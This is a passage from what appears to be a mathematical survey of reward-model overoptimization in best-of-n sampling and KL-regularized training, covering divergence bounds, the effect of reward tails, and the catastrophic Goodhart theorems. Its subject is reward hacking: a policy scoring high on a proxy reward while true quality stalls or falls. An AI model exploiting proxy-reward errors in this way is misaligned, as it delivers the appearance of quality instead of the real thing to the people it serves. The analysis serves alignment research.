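Mroueh's argument also works for other measures of how far two distributions differ, including the chi-squared divergence. This is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. For best-of-n it is at most

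∫₀¹ (n u^(n−1) − 1)² du = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

The bound on the chi-squared divergence is 1.29 for n = 4, about 499 for n = 1,000 and about 30,000 for n = 60,000. It grows like n/2, much faster than the KL distance, because squaring gives more weight to the responses whose probability has risen most. This makes the divergence useful for bounding how much a reward model's average error can grow under selection. Repeated responses loosen this bound too. If the top response has probability 1%, a policy that always returns it has a chi-squared divergence of 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and best-of-n can't exceed that at any n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove the same ceiling for exponentially tilted policies.

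### Estimating the true distance

A language model can report the probability ε that it assigned to the chosen response. Beirami and colleagues use this number in a corrected estimate:

(1 − ε)^n [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) ln((1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε).

The first term is the integral over quantiles from 0 to 1 − ε, calculated as if each response in that range had negligible probability. The second term is the exact contribution of a top-ranked response with probability ε. For two equally likely responses and n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, compared with a true value of 0.46 and a nominal value of 0.64.

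The estimate never exceeds the original formula. If ε is the probability of the response with the highest possible reward, the expression is a proven upper bound on the true distance. In practice nobody knows that response, so researchers use the probability of the chosen response instead and average over repeated runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is still an upper bound. They have not proved it, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. The estimate can vary widely between runs when a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some samples.

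Phan and colleagues analyse an alternative that needs only the selection weights w₁, …, wₙ of soft best-of-n, scaled to sum to 1. The average of Σ wᵢ ln(n wᵢ) over many samples is an upper bound on the KL distance of soft best-of-n, and it exceeds the KL distance of the corresponding tilted policy by less than ln 2. An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues depends only on n, λ and the range of the rewards, so it is the same whether the best responses are common or rare under the reference policy.

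In the limit of ordinary best-of-n, the weight-based estimate becomes ln(n/k), where k is the number of candidates that share the top reward. If k is 1, the estimate is ln n, which is up to one nat less accurate than the standard formula. With two equally likely responses, k is about n/2 and the estimate is close to the correct value, ln 2. Counting the candidates with the top reward is therefore a simple check that, unlike the estimate from ε, also detects ties between different responses.

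### Short answers and long text

The formula fails at the smallest n for prompts with few plausible responses. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on four prompts from a public set of instructions. For low-variety prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20. This was a severe test because one of the two rewards was the model's own log-probability, which makes the top-ranked response the most likely one and p as large as it can be. A learned reward model may rank a rarer phrasing highest, and the formula would then become loose only at a larger n.

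For long free text the error is usually negligible. If the tokens of a 100-token response have a geometric mean probability of 0.6, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²², and 60,000 samples will almost certainly not repeat it. But models with very predictable output can produce duplicate responses even at this length. If the geometric mean is 0.9, the probability is about 1 in 38,000, and 60,000 samples would contain the response 1.6 times on average.

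Sampling at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, has the same effect. It also changes the reference distribution, because the formula measures KL distance from the distribution that supplied the candidates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* drew its best-of-n candidates at a temperature of 0.7, so the formula gives the distance from the model at that temperature, which differs from the distance from the same model at a temperature of 1.

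On math problems, written reasoning makes almost every response distinct, so the formula is nearly exact for the full text. The KL distance between the distributions of final answers can be much smaller, because many different solutions reach the same answer.

### What the error does to a fitted curve

Experiments average over prompts, but this doesn't remove the error. The formula is either exact or too high for each prompt, so errors on different prompts can't cancel. Beirami and colleagues therefore conclude that the formula is also an upper bound on the average.

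If half the prompts in a set have only one plausible answer and half call for long free text, the first half contributes almost no KL distance. The true average is then about half the nominal value, and the true d is about the nominal d divided by √2. If a fit against the nominal d gives R = d(1 − 0.2d), which peaks at d = 2.5, the same data follow R = d(1.41 − 0.4d) against the true d, which peaks at d = 1.77. The peak height is 1.25 in both cases, but the nominal fit puts the peak at twice the true KL distance and halves β. Both curves fit equally well, so the error can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

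The distortion is less regular when responses start to repeat partway along the curve. The nominal distance is accurate up to that point, but then it keeps increasing after the policy has almost stopped changing, so the gold reward appears to level off. This could hide a decline or make it look gentler. The true distance can also stop rising and then start again. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, there are five possible responses. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The true distance stays near 1.4 nats from about n = 20 to n = 200, while the formula rises from 2.0 to 4.3. Once n is large enough to find the best response, the true distance climbs towards 9.2 nats.

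The error also affects comparisons with reinforcement learning, where researchers estimate the KL distance from the policy's actual probabilities. When both methods are plotted against KL distance, the formula places best-of-n too far to the right, which makes it look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published trade-offs between reward and KL distance conservative for best-of-n.

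The size of the error for Gao and colleagues' curves depends on how many prompts had short or predictable answers. Their riddle about the sponge suggests that some did. If most prompts called for long answers, the nominal d is close to the true one, and a derivation can use the formula unchanged.

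## Deriving the initial rise from reward tails

How fast the average reward can rise with d depends on how much rewards vary among the reference policy's responses. If those rewards are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, no policy can gain more on average than

σ√(2 KL) = √2 σ d.

This limit is a straight line through the origin. It holds for any method of optimization and any reward, so it applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. Mroueh proved it for language models, and Russo and Zou had earlier proved a closely related result in statistics.

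### The proof

The proof rests on the entropy inequality. For any policy π and any function f of the response,

(average of f under π) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln(average of e^f under π₀).

To see why, let π_f be the reference policy reweighted by e^f. The KL distance from π to π_f equals the right-hand side minus the left-hand side. A KL distance is never negative, so the inequality holds, and the two sides are equal only if π = π_f.

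Now let f be t(r − μ), where r is the reward, μ is the reference policy's average reward and t is any positive number. The left-hand side becomes t times the gain in average reward. The definition of sub-Gaussian limits the logarithm on the right to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

Since t is free, we can choose it to minimize the right-hand side. Increasing t shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The minimum is at t = √(2 KL)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(KL/2) and add up to σ√(2 KL).

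In the two-response example, rewards run from 0 to 1, so σ is 1/2 and the limit is 0.707d. This matches the line that the small-change argument gave near the origin, and the proof extends it to every distance.

Repeating the proof with −t(r − μ) gives the same limit on losses, so the average reward must stay between −√2 σd and √2 σd.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied an analyst who computes many estimates from one data set and chooses which to report. They proved that the choice biases the reported estimate by at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. Mutual information is the average KL distance between the distribution of the choice given the estimates and its distribution before they are known. If the analyst always reports the largest of m independent, identically distributed estimates, I is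 ln m and the limit is σ√(2 ln m). For best-of-n, Mroueh replaces ln m with the smaller ln n − (n − 1)/n, which lowers the limit at n = 1,000 from 3.72σ to 3.44σ.

### Policies that reach the limit

A normally distributed reward reaches the limit exactly under exponential tilting. Tilting with penalty λ shifts a normal reward with standard deviation σ up by σ²/λ and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL distance is σ²/(2λ²), so the limit, σ√(2 KL), equals the shift of σ²/λ. Reward therefore rises linearly with d, with slope √2 σ.

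Best-of-n comes close. For a standard normal reward, its gain is the expected maximum of n draws:

| n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 4.27 |
| Limit, √(2 KL) | 1.67 | 2.69 | 3.44 | 4.47 |

Best-of-n reaches 92% of the limit at n = 10 and 96% at n = 60,000, and the ratio tends slowly to 1. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a standard approximation for the maximum, √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)). The subtracted term falls only from 0.60 at n = 1,000 to 0.53 at n = 60,000.

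For other rewards, the tilted policy still has the largest gain at its KL distance, but the curve may not be straight. Near the origin its slope is √2 s, where s is the reward's standard deviation. The scale σ is never smaller than s and can be much larger. For example, if 1% of responses are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, then s is 0.10 but the smallest valid σ is 0.33. The curve starts with a slope of 0.14 and steepens. When the policy is correct 99% of the time, its total gain divided by d is 0.46, which is exactly √2 σ. For rewards close to normal, s and σ are nearly equal.

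The same reasoning gives the initial slope of the gold reward when the optimization uses a proxy. Weak tilting raises the average gold reward by the covariance of the two rewards divided by λ, and d is the proxy's standard deviation divided by √2 λ. The slope is therefore √2 s times the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards, where s is now the standard deviation of the gold reward. Any positive correlation makes the gold reward rise at first, in proportion to d. This is an estimate rather than a limit, and it completes the first of the five tasks for exponential tilting.

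### Heavier tails bend the curve upwards

Some light-tailed rewards, including exponential ones, aren't sub-Gaussian. Mroueh covers many of them with a weaker condition called sub-gamma. It requires the logarithm of the average of e^(t(r − μ)) to be at most t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c, where the constant c measures how far the exponential part of the tail stretches. When c = 0, this is the sub-Gaussian condition for positive t.

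The proof changes in one step. Writing 1/t as c + v turns the inequality into

gain ≤ c KL + v KL + σ²/(2v),

and the best v is σ/√(2 KL). The limit becomes σ√(2 KL) + c KL, or √2 σd + cd². It has the same slope at the origin as before but curves upwards, and at large distances the reward can grow in proportion to the KL distance itself.

An exponential reward with mean 1 satisfies the condition with σ = c = 1. At n = 1,000, best-of-n gains 6.49, about twice the 3.24 it gains for a normal reward with the same standard deviation. The best possible policy at the same KL divergence gains 8.12, and the sub-gamma limit is 9.35. Increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 adds 4.1 to the gain for the exponential reward but only 1.0 for the normal one.

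The limit depends only on the reference policy's rewards, so a better optimization algorithm can't raise it, though Mroueh points out that a reference policy whose rewards have a fatter upper tail could.

### Variation within a prompt sets σ

A policy can change its response to a prompt, but it can't choose the prompts, so it can't gain reward from differences between prompts at any KL distance. Suppose responses to an easy prompt have rewards around 3 and responses to a hard prompt have rewards around −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each prompt. Pooling all the responses gives a standard deviation of 3.04, which would imply a maximum gain of 4.3d. But if the rewards within each prompt are normal, the correct σ is 0.5 and the maximum gain is 0.71d.

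Mroueh therefore proves the inequality for one prompt at a time and then averages. If σ differs between prompts, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average gain is still at most √2 σd, where σ is now the root mean square of the prompts' scales and d is computed from the average KL distance.

For normal rewards, tilting with a single λ reaches this limit because it shifts the policy furthest on the prompts where rewards vary most. Best-of-n uses the same n for every prompt, so its gain depends on the plain average of the scales. If half the prompts have a scale of 0.2 and half have a scale of 1, the root mean square is 0.72 and the average is 0.60. Ideal tilting therefore has an advantage over best-of-n when scales differ across prompts. PPO did not show this advantage in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where it used far more KL distance than best-of-n.

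### Testing the fitted laws

The best-of-n law, d(α − βd), has slope α at the origin, so it stays within the limit at all distances only if α is at most √2 σ. The smallest n that involves any selection is 2, where d is 0.44, and at that distance α can be as large as √2 σ + 0.44β.

Gao and colleagues scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1. If they computed that variance across all prompts together, it includes the differences between prompts. For rewards that are close to normal within each prompt, σ is then below 1 and α must be below about 1.41. If half the variance lies between prompts, σ is 0.71 and α can be at most 1, which only just allows the earlier example of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

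The reinforcement-learning law, d(α − β ln d), breaks the limit near the origin. Its average slope, α − β ln d, exceeds √2 σ whenever

d < exp((α − √2 σ)/β).

The table gives the KL distance, in nats, below which the law predicts more reward than any policy can achieve. α is 1 in every row.

| β | σ = 1 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.5 | Peak of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
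| 0.4 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 1.0 | 19 | about 3,000 |

With σ = 1, the impossible stretch is so short that few measurements would fall in it. With σ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, it covers over 40% of the KL distance to the peak. A logarithmic fit with such coefficients would be wrong over much of the rise, even if its R² were high.

Gao and colleagues suspected that the law fails near the origin. The limit confirms this and gives a distance at which to look for the failure. Assuming sub-gamma tails doesn't fix the law, because their limit also has a finite slope at the origin. Both replacements that the researchers tried can satisfy the limit if α is small enough, so the logarithm's better fit is evidence about the later part of the curve, not about how it begins.

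### Measured reward tails

How useful σ is depends on how rewards are distributed within a prompt. In the experiments in *BEACON* (2025), which proposes a rule for when to stop sampling, a Nemotron reward model's scores for one prompt were often roughly normal, with a mean and variance that differed from prompt to prompt. But some prompts had mostly high scores and a few very low ones. These low outliers increase the standard deviation without making high scores more common, so a normal curve fitted to all the scores would overstate the gain from best-of-n.

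Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, looked at the upper tail separately. They took two partial solutions that a small Llama model had written to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, sampled 5,000 completions of each, and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores gave an R² of 0.985 in one case and 0.971 in the other. A truncated normal (the part of a normal curve above a cutoff) fitted to the top 20% of scores gave 0.996 and 0.999. In nine further cases, the bulk of the distribution was often skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% still followed a normal curve.

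This is good evidence for sub-Gaussian tails over the range the samples cover. However, only about five of 5,000 scores lie in the top 0.1%, and best-of-1,000 selects a response from that region 63% of the time. The fits could miss a change in the tail beyond that point. They also describe only completions of a fixed opening, whereas scores for a whole prompt mix many openings, and the openings with the widest spread dominate the far tail.

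Yano and colleagues fitted reward scores from another set of mathematics problems with the distribution families that extreme-value theory predicts for maxima, and found reasonable fits. One of those families is heavy-tailed, so the result is compatible with a sub-Gaussian tail but doesn't establish it.

Aouad and colleagues chose four prompts without looking at the rewards, then plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side (skewness from −0.75 to −0.22). A short upper tail means that even a perfect proxy would fall below the straight line √2 sd as n grows. The long lower tail leaves more room for losses than a normal distribution with the same spread would.

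### Why the proxy curves bend

The proxy reward allows a direct test, because best-of-n picks the sample with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, the gain per unit of d would rise slightly, from 1.30 standard deviations at n = 10 to 1.35 at n = 60,000. In the proxy curves that Gao and colleagues measured, it falls slightly instead, mostly at small d.

A normal upper tail that is narrower than the distribution as a whole would produce this shape. If the tail matches a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, Li and colleagues show that for large n the expected maximum is close to m + τE(n), where E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normals. Take a reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whose upper tail has m = 0.3 and τ = 0.8:

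| n | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.90 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gain in proxy reward | 2.31 | 2.89 | 3.72 |
| Gain per unit of d | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.18 |

From n = 100 onwards the curve is almost straight, with a slope of about 1.12, but the line doesn't pass through the origin. Forcing a fitted line through the origin gives systematic errors of the kind that Gao and colleagues saw.

Repeated responses could cause a similar bend, because they make the nominal d too large. Telling the two explanations apart would require the score distributions for individual prompts. These proxies are less likely to have exponential upper tails, because those would bend the curve upwards.

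### A limit without a peak

Reward tails account for a rise proportional to d and for its maximum slope. They don't produce a peak, because the limit √2 σd keeps rising. Under the best-of-n law, the gold reward at its peak is αd/2, which is at most half the limit if α is at most √2 σ.

Mroueh also derives limits that account for the tails of the optimized policy's rewards. These limits can be lower than √2 σd, but they don't imply a decline either.

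The matching limit on losses does rule out the fitted decline at extreme distances. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and σ = 1, the best-of-n law falls below −√2 σd at about d = 12, or 146 nats, so the loss can't keep growing as the square of d. Before that point, whether the gold reward rises or falls depends on how good the proxy's highest-ranked responses are, which σ doesn't measure.

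## Adding an error that is independent of quality

The simplest way to determine how good the proxy's highest-ranked responses are is to write the proxy reward as a sum,

r̂ = g + η,

where g is the gold reward and η is a reward error independent of g. Independence means that, among the reference policy's responses to a given prompt, good and bad responses draw their errors from the same distribution. A response with a very high proxy reward may then be very good, very lucky or a mixture of the two, and the shapes of the two distributions determine which is most likely. Under this assumption, selecting for a higher proxy reward can't push the average gold reward below its starting value. With most familiar error distributions, the gold reward never falls at all.

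### Normal errors

Suppose that g and η are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_g and σ_η, and let

k = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_η²).

The covariance of g with r̂ is σ_g², so g − k r̂ has zero covariance with r̂. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so g − k r̂ averages zero at every level of the proxy reward. Responses with proxy reward x therefore have an average gold reward of kx.

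Gao and colleagues prove this identity and an approximate version for normally distributed gold rewards and small bounded errors. They call the shortfall regressional Goodhart. It occurs because optimization selects for both quality and error, in proportion to their variances.

Any method that chooses responses by proxy reward alone gains exactly k times as much gold reward as proxy reward. If both standard deviations are 1, then k is 1/2, and best-of-n gains 2.29 in gold reward at n = 1,000 and 3.02 at n = 60,000. Under exponential tilting, the gold reward is proportional to d, with slope √2 σ_g√k, so β is zero in the form d(α − βd). Under best-of-n, the gain per unit of d rises slightly with n, so the fitted β would be slightly negative.

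Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their identity. In their experiments, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, so either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved. They interpret the gap between the proxy reward's slope and α as regressional Goodhart and attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

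### Tilting never lowers the gold reward

Under exponential tilting, the gold reward doesn't decline even if the distributions aren't normal. Tilting multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r̂/λ), which equals e^(g/λ) · e^(η/λ). If g and η are independent before tilting, each factor changes only the distribution of its own variable. The gold reward therefore has the same distribution as if we had tilted by g itself with the same λ.

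*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the general case, in which a spurious component in the reward multiplies the ideal tilt by an extra factor that depends on how the component varies with true quality. If the component is independent of quality, this factor is the same at every level of quality, so it cancels.

If t = 1/λ and M(t) is the reference policy's average of e^(tg), the average gold reward after tilting is M′(t)/M(t). Its derivative with respect to t is M″/M − (M′/M)², which is the variance of g under the tilted policy. A variance is never negative, so lowering λ can't reduce the average gold reward on any prompt or on average over prompts.

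The error still reduces how much the gold reward rises for a given KL distance. Since g and η stay independent, the KL distance is the sum of the distances that their two distributions have moved. With equal variances, half of the KL distance comes from shifting η toward higher values, and only the other half contributes to raising the gold reward.

### The starting value is a floor

Best-of-n also favours higher proxy rewards, though it isn't exactly tilting. Any such rule multiplies the probability of a response by a weight w(r̂) that never decreases as r̂ rises and averages 1 over the reference policy. (For best-of-n, the weight at quantile u is n u^(n−1).) The change in average gold reward is the covariance of g and w(g + η).

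To find its sign, hold η fixed and draw two independent gold rewards, g and g′. The product

(g − g′) · (w(g + η) − w(g′ + η))

is never negative, because the larger gold reward gets at least as large a weight. Half the average of this product is the covariance of g and w(g + η) at that value of η, so the covariance is never negative either. Independence makes the average of g the same at every η, so averaging these covariances over η gives the overall covariance. The gold reward therefore can't fall below its starting value.

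The proof requires no assumptions about the error's tail or variance. It also holds if the proxy reward is any increasing function of g + η, so it covers proxies whose scores are on the wrong scale.

If a best-of-n curve really falls below its starting value, then the error must depend on quality for at least some prompts. Gui and colleagues' result implies the same. They used a reward model that couldn't see the questions, and its top 1% of answers were worse than average. Keeping the top 1% favours higher proxy rewards, as best-of-n does, so the same argument applies. A fall under PPO is weaker evidence, because training can also change the policy in ways unrelated to the proxy reward.

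### When a peak is possible

If the error is independent of quality, the gold reward can peak and then fall to a value above its starting point, but only for some error distributions. Let f_η be the density of the error. Among responses with proxy reward x, the density of gold reward g is proportional to its original density times f_η(x − g). Raising x to x′ multiplies this product by f_η(x′ − g)/f_η(x − g). When ln f_η is concave, this factor increases with g, so a higher proxy reward shifts the whole distribution of gold rewards upwards. The conditional gold curve then always rises, and best-of-n never has a peak.

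Normal, uniform, logistic and exponential errors all have concave log-densities. The result holds for any distribution of gold rewards.

If the gold reward is normal, there is also an exact formula for the curve. Let f be the density of the proxy reward. Differentiating f(x), written as an average over η of the normal density at x − η, gives

(average g at proxy reward x) = −σ_g² f′(x)/f(x).

The average gold reward at x is therefore σ_g² times the rate at which the logarithm of the proxy's density falls. It declines with x only where that rate decreases, as in a heavy tail or before a second bump.

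Errors with light tails can produce a second bump. Suppose the gold reward is a standard normal and one response in 1,000 gets a bonus of 10 points, regardless of its quality. The error is bounded, so it is sub-Gaussian. Yet the gold reward under best-of-n falls by more than half and then recovers:

| n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold reward | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.37 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 2.31 |

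At n = 3,000, the sample usually contains a few responses with the bonus, and the best of a few is mediocre. At n = 60,000, the sample contains about 60, and the best of those is usually better. So an independent error with light tails can cause overoptimization over a finite range of n, even if the gold reward eventually rises without limit.

### How the error's tail determines the final level

The upper tail of the error determines how the gold reward behaves as n grows without limit. The table gives this behaviour far out in the tail for a normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation 1. These results follow from the formula above and the typical size of the largest of n proxy rewards.

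| Chance of an error above x | Gold reward at proxy reward x | Gold reward under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | kx | Rises in proportion to d |
| e^(−cx) | Approaches c | Levels off at c |
| e^(−√x) | Falls like 1/(2√x) | Falls like 1/d² |
| Proportional to 1/x^ν | Falls like (ν + 1)/x | Falls like e^(−d²/ν) |

None of these errors produces the fitted law d(α − βd). Where the gold reward falls, it levels off towards zero, whereas the fitted law falls faster and faster as d grows and becomes negative.

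The exponential distribution is the boundary between error distributions under which the gold reward keeps growing and those under which it declines. An exponential error is memoryless, meaning that each additional point of error reduces its probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. Once the proxy reward is high enough, raising it further therefore increases the error and leaves the gold reward unchanged.

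El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove this exactly for a gold reward spread uniformly between 0 and 1. If the error has density c e^(−cx) and c = 5, the correlation between proxy and gold is 0.82 overall. Selecting the top 20% raises the average gold reward from 0.50 to 0.81, and selecting more strictly has no further effect. (The formula in terms of c is right, but the paper converts c into a noise-to-signal ratio incorrectly, by treating the variance of the uniform distribution as 1 when it is 1/12.)

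El-Mhamdi and Hoang mainly measure the correlation between proxy and gold among the top-ranked options, which can fall a long way while the gold reward keeps rising. For normal rewards and errors with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all responses, 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.25 in the top 0.1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the average gold reward still grows without limit. With a power-law error whose tail is thicker than the gold reward's, the correlation among top scores becomes negative, which corresponds to the falling part of the conditional gold curve.

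El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With ρ = 0.9, the limit is the top 48%. The rule can be far too strict. In the example that follows, ρ is 0.5 and the limit exceeds 100%, so any selection would break the rule, but the gold reward rises until n is about 20.

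### A worked heavy-tailed error

Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom looks roughly like a normal distribution in the middle, but its tail shrinks like 1/x³. Let the error have this distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.73, and let the gold reward be a standard normal. The average gold reward at proxy reward x is then

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
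| Average gold reward | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Up to about 3, a higher proxy reward mostly indicates a better response. Beyond that, a huge error becomes a more likely explanation than an unusually high gold reward plus a moderate error. For large x, the density of the error is proportional to 1/x⁴ and the slope of its logarithm is −4/x, so the average gold reward falls like 4/x.

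The largest of n proxy rewards grows like the cube root of n, so the gold reward under best-of-n eventually shrinks like 1/n^(1/3). Because ln n is about one nat more than the KL distance, the gold reward is then roughly 2.5 e^(−KL/3), and each additional nat of KL distance reduces the remaining gain by 28%.

The next table compares the result with the result for a normal error of the same standard deviation, and with a best-of-n law whose coefficients reproduce the Student-t peak.

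| n | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.18 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Normal error | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 2.14 |
| Student-t error | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| d(1.20 − 0.41d) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.49 | −0.31 |

Near the peak, the Student-t curve and the fitted law are almost indistinguishable. At n = 1,000 the Student-t curve is clearly lower, but by n = 60,000 it has flattened just above zero, while the law is negative. A heavy-tailed independent error therefore produces the rise, the peak and a decline, but the decline has the wrong shape.

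### The catastrophic Goodhart theorems

Kwa and colleagues proved six theorems about how error tails affect optimization. Three of them concern policies that stay close to the reference policy, and these don't require the error to be independent of quality.

By Theorem 1, if a reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0 some distribution has an average reward above M and a KL distance below ε from the original distribution. The proof uses a distribution whose chance of exceeding a high threshold t is raised to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, since a probability of c/t moves to rewards above t. The KL distance is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original chance of exceeding t. In a heavy tail, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL distance goes to zero as t increases.

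For example, suppose the chance that the reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. With t = 10,000 and c = 10, the new distribution exceeds 10,000 with probability 0.001 instead of 10⁻¹². The average reward rises by 15, and the KL distance is only 0.02 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, no policy at that distance could raise the average by more than 0.2.

By Theorem 2, if rewards are light-tailed, a bounded KL distance bounds the average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the distance does. The entropy inequality behind the square-root bound gives the same result.

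Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. A model builds its response token by token, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof reweights the probabilities of whole texts according to their reward, then derives the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL distance between the text distributions equals the KL distance between the reward distributions.

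Together, the three theorems describe catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a gold reward no better than the reference policy's. The gold reward hardly changes because the policy hardly changes. A high proxy reward and a low KL distance therefore don't guarantee any improvement, but the theorems don't yield a curve that rises and falls.

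Theorems 5 and 6 do assume independence, and they model optimization as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t.

Theorem 5 assumes that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Under this condition, when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost always only one of them is large. If the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's, the average gold reward above the threshold t returns to the reference policy's average as t rises. The proof divides responses by gold reward. For moderate gold rewards, the error's tail is so flat that the chance of passing the threshold barely depends on quality. Extreme gold rewards, or moderately large values of both g and η, are too rare to affect the result.

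Theorem 6 covers errors for which the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, goes to zero as t rises. If the gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward of responses that pass the threshold t then grows without limit. For any level c, the proof compares responses with gold rewards below c to those above c + 1. The lower group needs an error at least one point larger to pass, so its chance of passing, relative to the upper group's, goes to zero as t rises. An exponential error falls between Theorems 5 and 6 because its ratio is a constant between 0 and 1.

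Both results also hold for best-of-n, whose weight n u^(n−1) is a weighted average of threshold rules. As n grows, the average puts nearly all of its weight on very high thresholds.

Kwa and colleagues checked this in simulations with n up to 65,536, using a gold reward with standard deviation 2 and, in most cases, an error with standard deviation 1. With normal errors, the gold reward kept rising. In five of six combinations with Student-t or lognormal errors, it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. With Lévy-distributed errors, which have infinite variance, the gold reward never rose clearly above zero. They averaged 100 trials at each n, which leaves a standard error of about 0.2, so the positions of the peaks are approximate. Theorem 5 does not cover one combination, a lognormal error with a Student-t gold reward. There the gold reward should recover at some much larger n, because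 its power-law tail is eventually thicker than the error's lognormal tail.

### Theorem 4 fails for exponential errors

Theorem 4 is again about KL-regularized optimization. According to the theorem, if the gold reward and the error are both light-tailed, the gold reward has no upper limit and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's gold reward goes to infinity as the penalty λ goes to zero. The formal statement omits the independence assumption, although the section heading and the paper's introduction include it.

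The theorem can't hold as worded, because exponential errors count as light-tailed. With an error density of e^(−x), the average of e^(η/λ) is finite only if λ is greater than 1. At smaller values the objective has no maximum, so there is no optimal policy whose limit one could take. As λ falls towards 1, the KL distance goes to infinity, but the gold reward doesn't. For a standard normal gold reward, tilting gives an average of 1/λ, which stays below 1:

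| KL distance (nats) | 1 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward, exponential error | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Gold reward, normal error with the same variance | 1 | 2 | 3.16 | No limit |

The published proof also has a gap. It splits the tilted policy at its median proxy reward, and the last step assumes that the average gold reward is infinite, which is the claim being proved.

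The theorem holds under the stronger assumption that the averages of e^(tg) and e^(tη) are finite for every t. The tilted policy then exists for every λ. Under independence, its gold reward is the same as if we had tilted on the gold reward itself, and it approaches the highest possible gold reward as λ goes to zero. Normal and bounded errors meet the condition.

### Whether training finds such policies

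Theorems 1 to 3 show that there are policies with a high proxy reward and a low KL distance but no improvement in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find them. Many other kinds of policy also score well, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL distance grow together, which could let the gold reward grow too.

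They worry more about a capped KL distance, which matters because many training set-ups adjust the penalty to hold the distance near a target. They expect the gold reward to end up near its starting value in that case. A calculation with exact tilting supports this, using the Student-t error from above, cut off at ±1,000 so that the optimum exists. At a KL distance of about 10 nats, the optimal policy puts half its probability on responses with errors near 1,000 and gains only 0.02 in gold reward, compared with 4.47 if there were no error. Best-of-n gains 0.09 at the same distance. Even here, tilting doesn't make the gold reward decline.

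A policy can learn to produce the extreme responses only if some of them turn up during training. A reader raised this objection in the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post of the theorems, and added that the responses' huge rewards would make them easy to spot. In the example for Theorem 1, the reference policy produces a reward above 10,000 once in 10¹² responses, so training that starts from it would almost certainly never produce one. The post had called it impossible to tell a policy that has learned to produce extreme responses from the reference policy by watching its actions. The person who replied accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but was still concerned about future training methods that optimize better or whose workings people can't observe.

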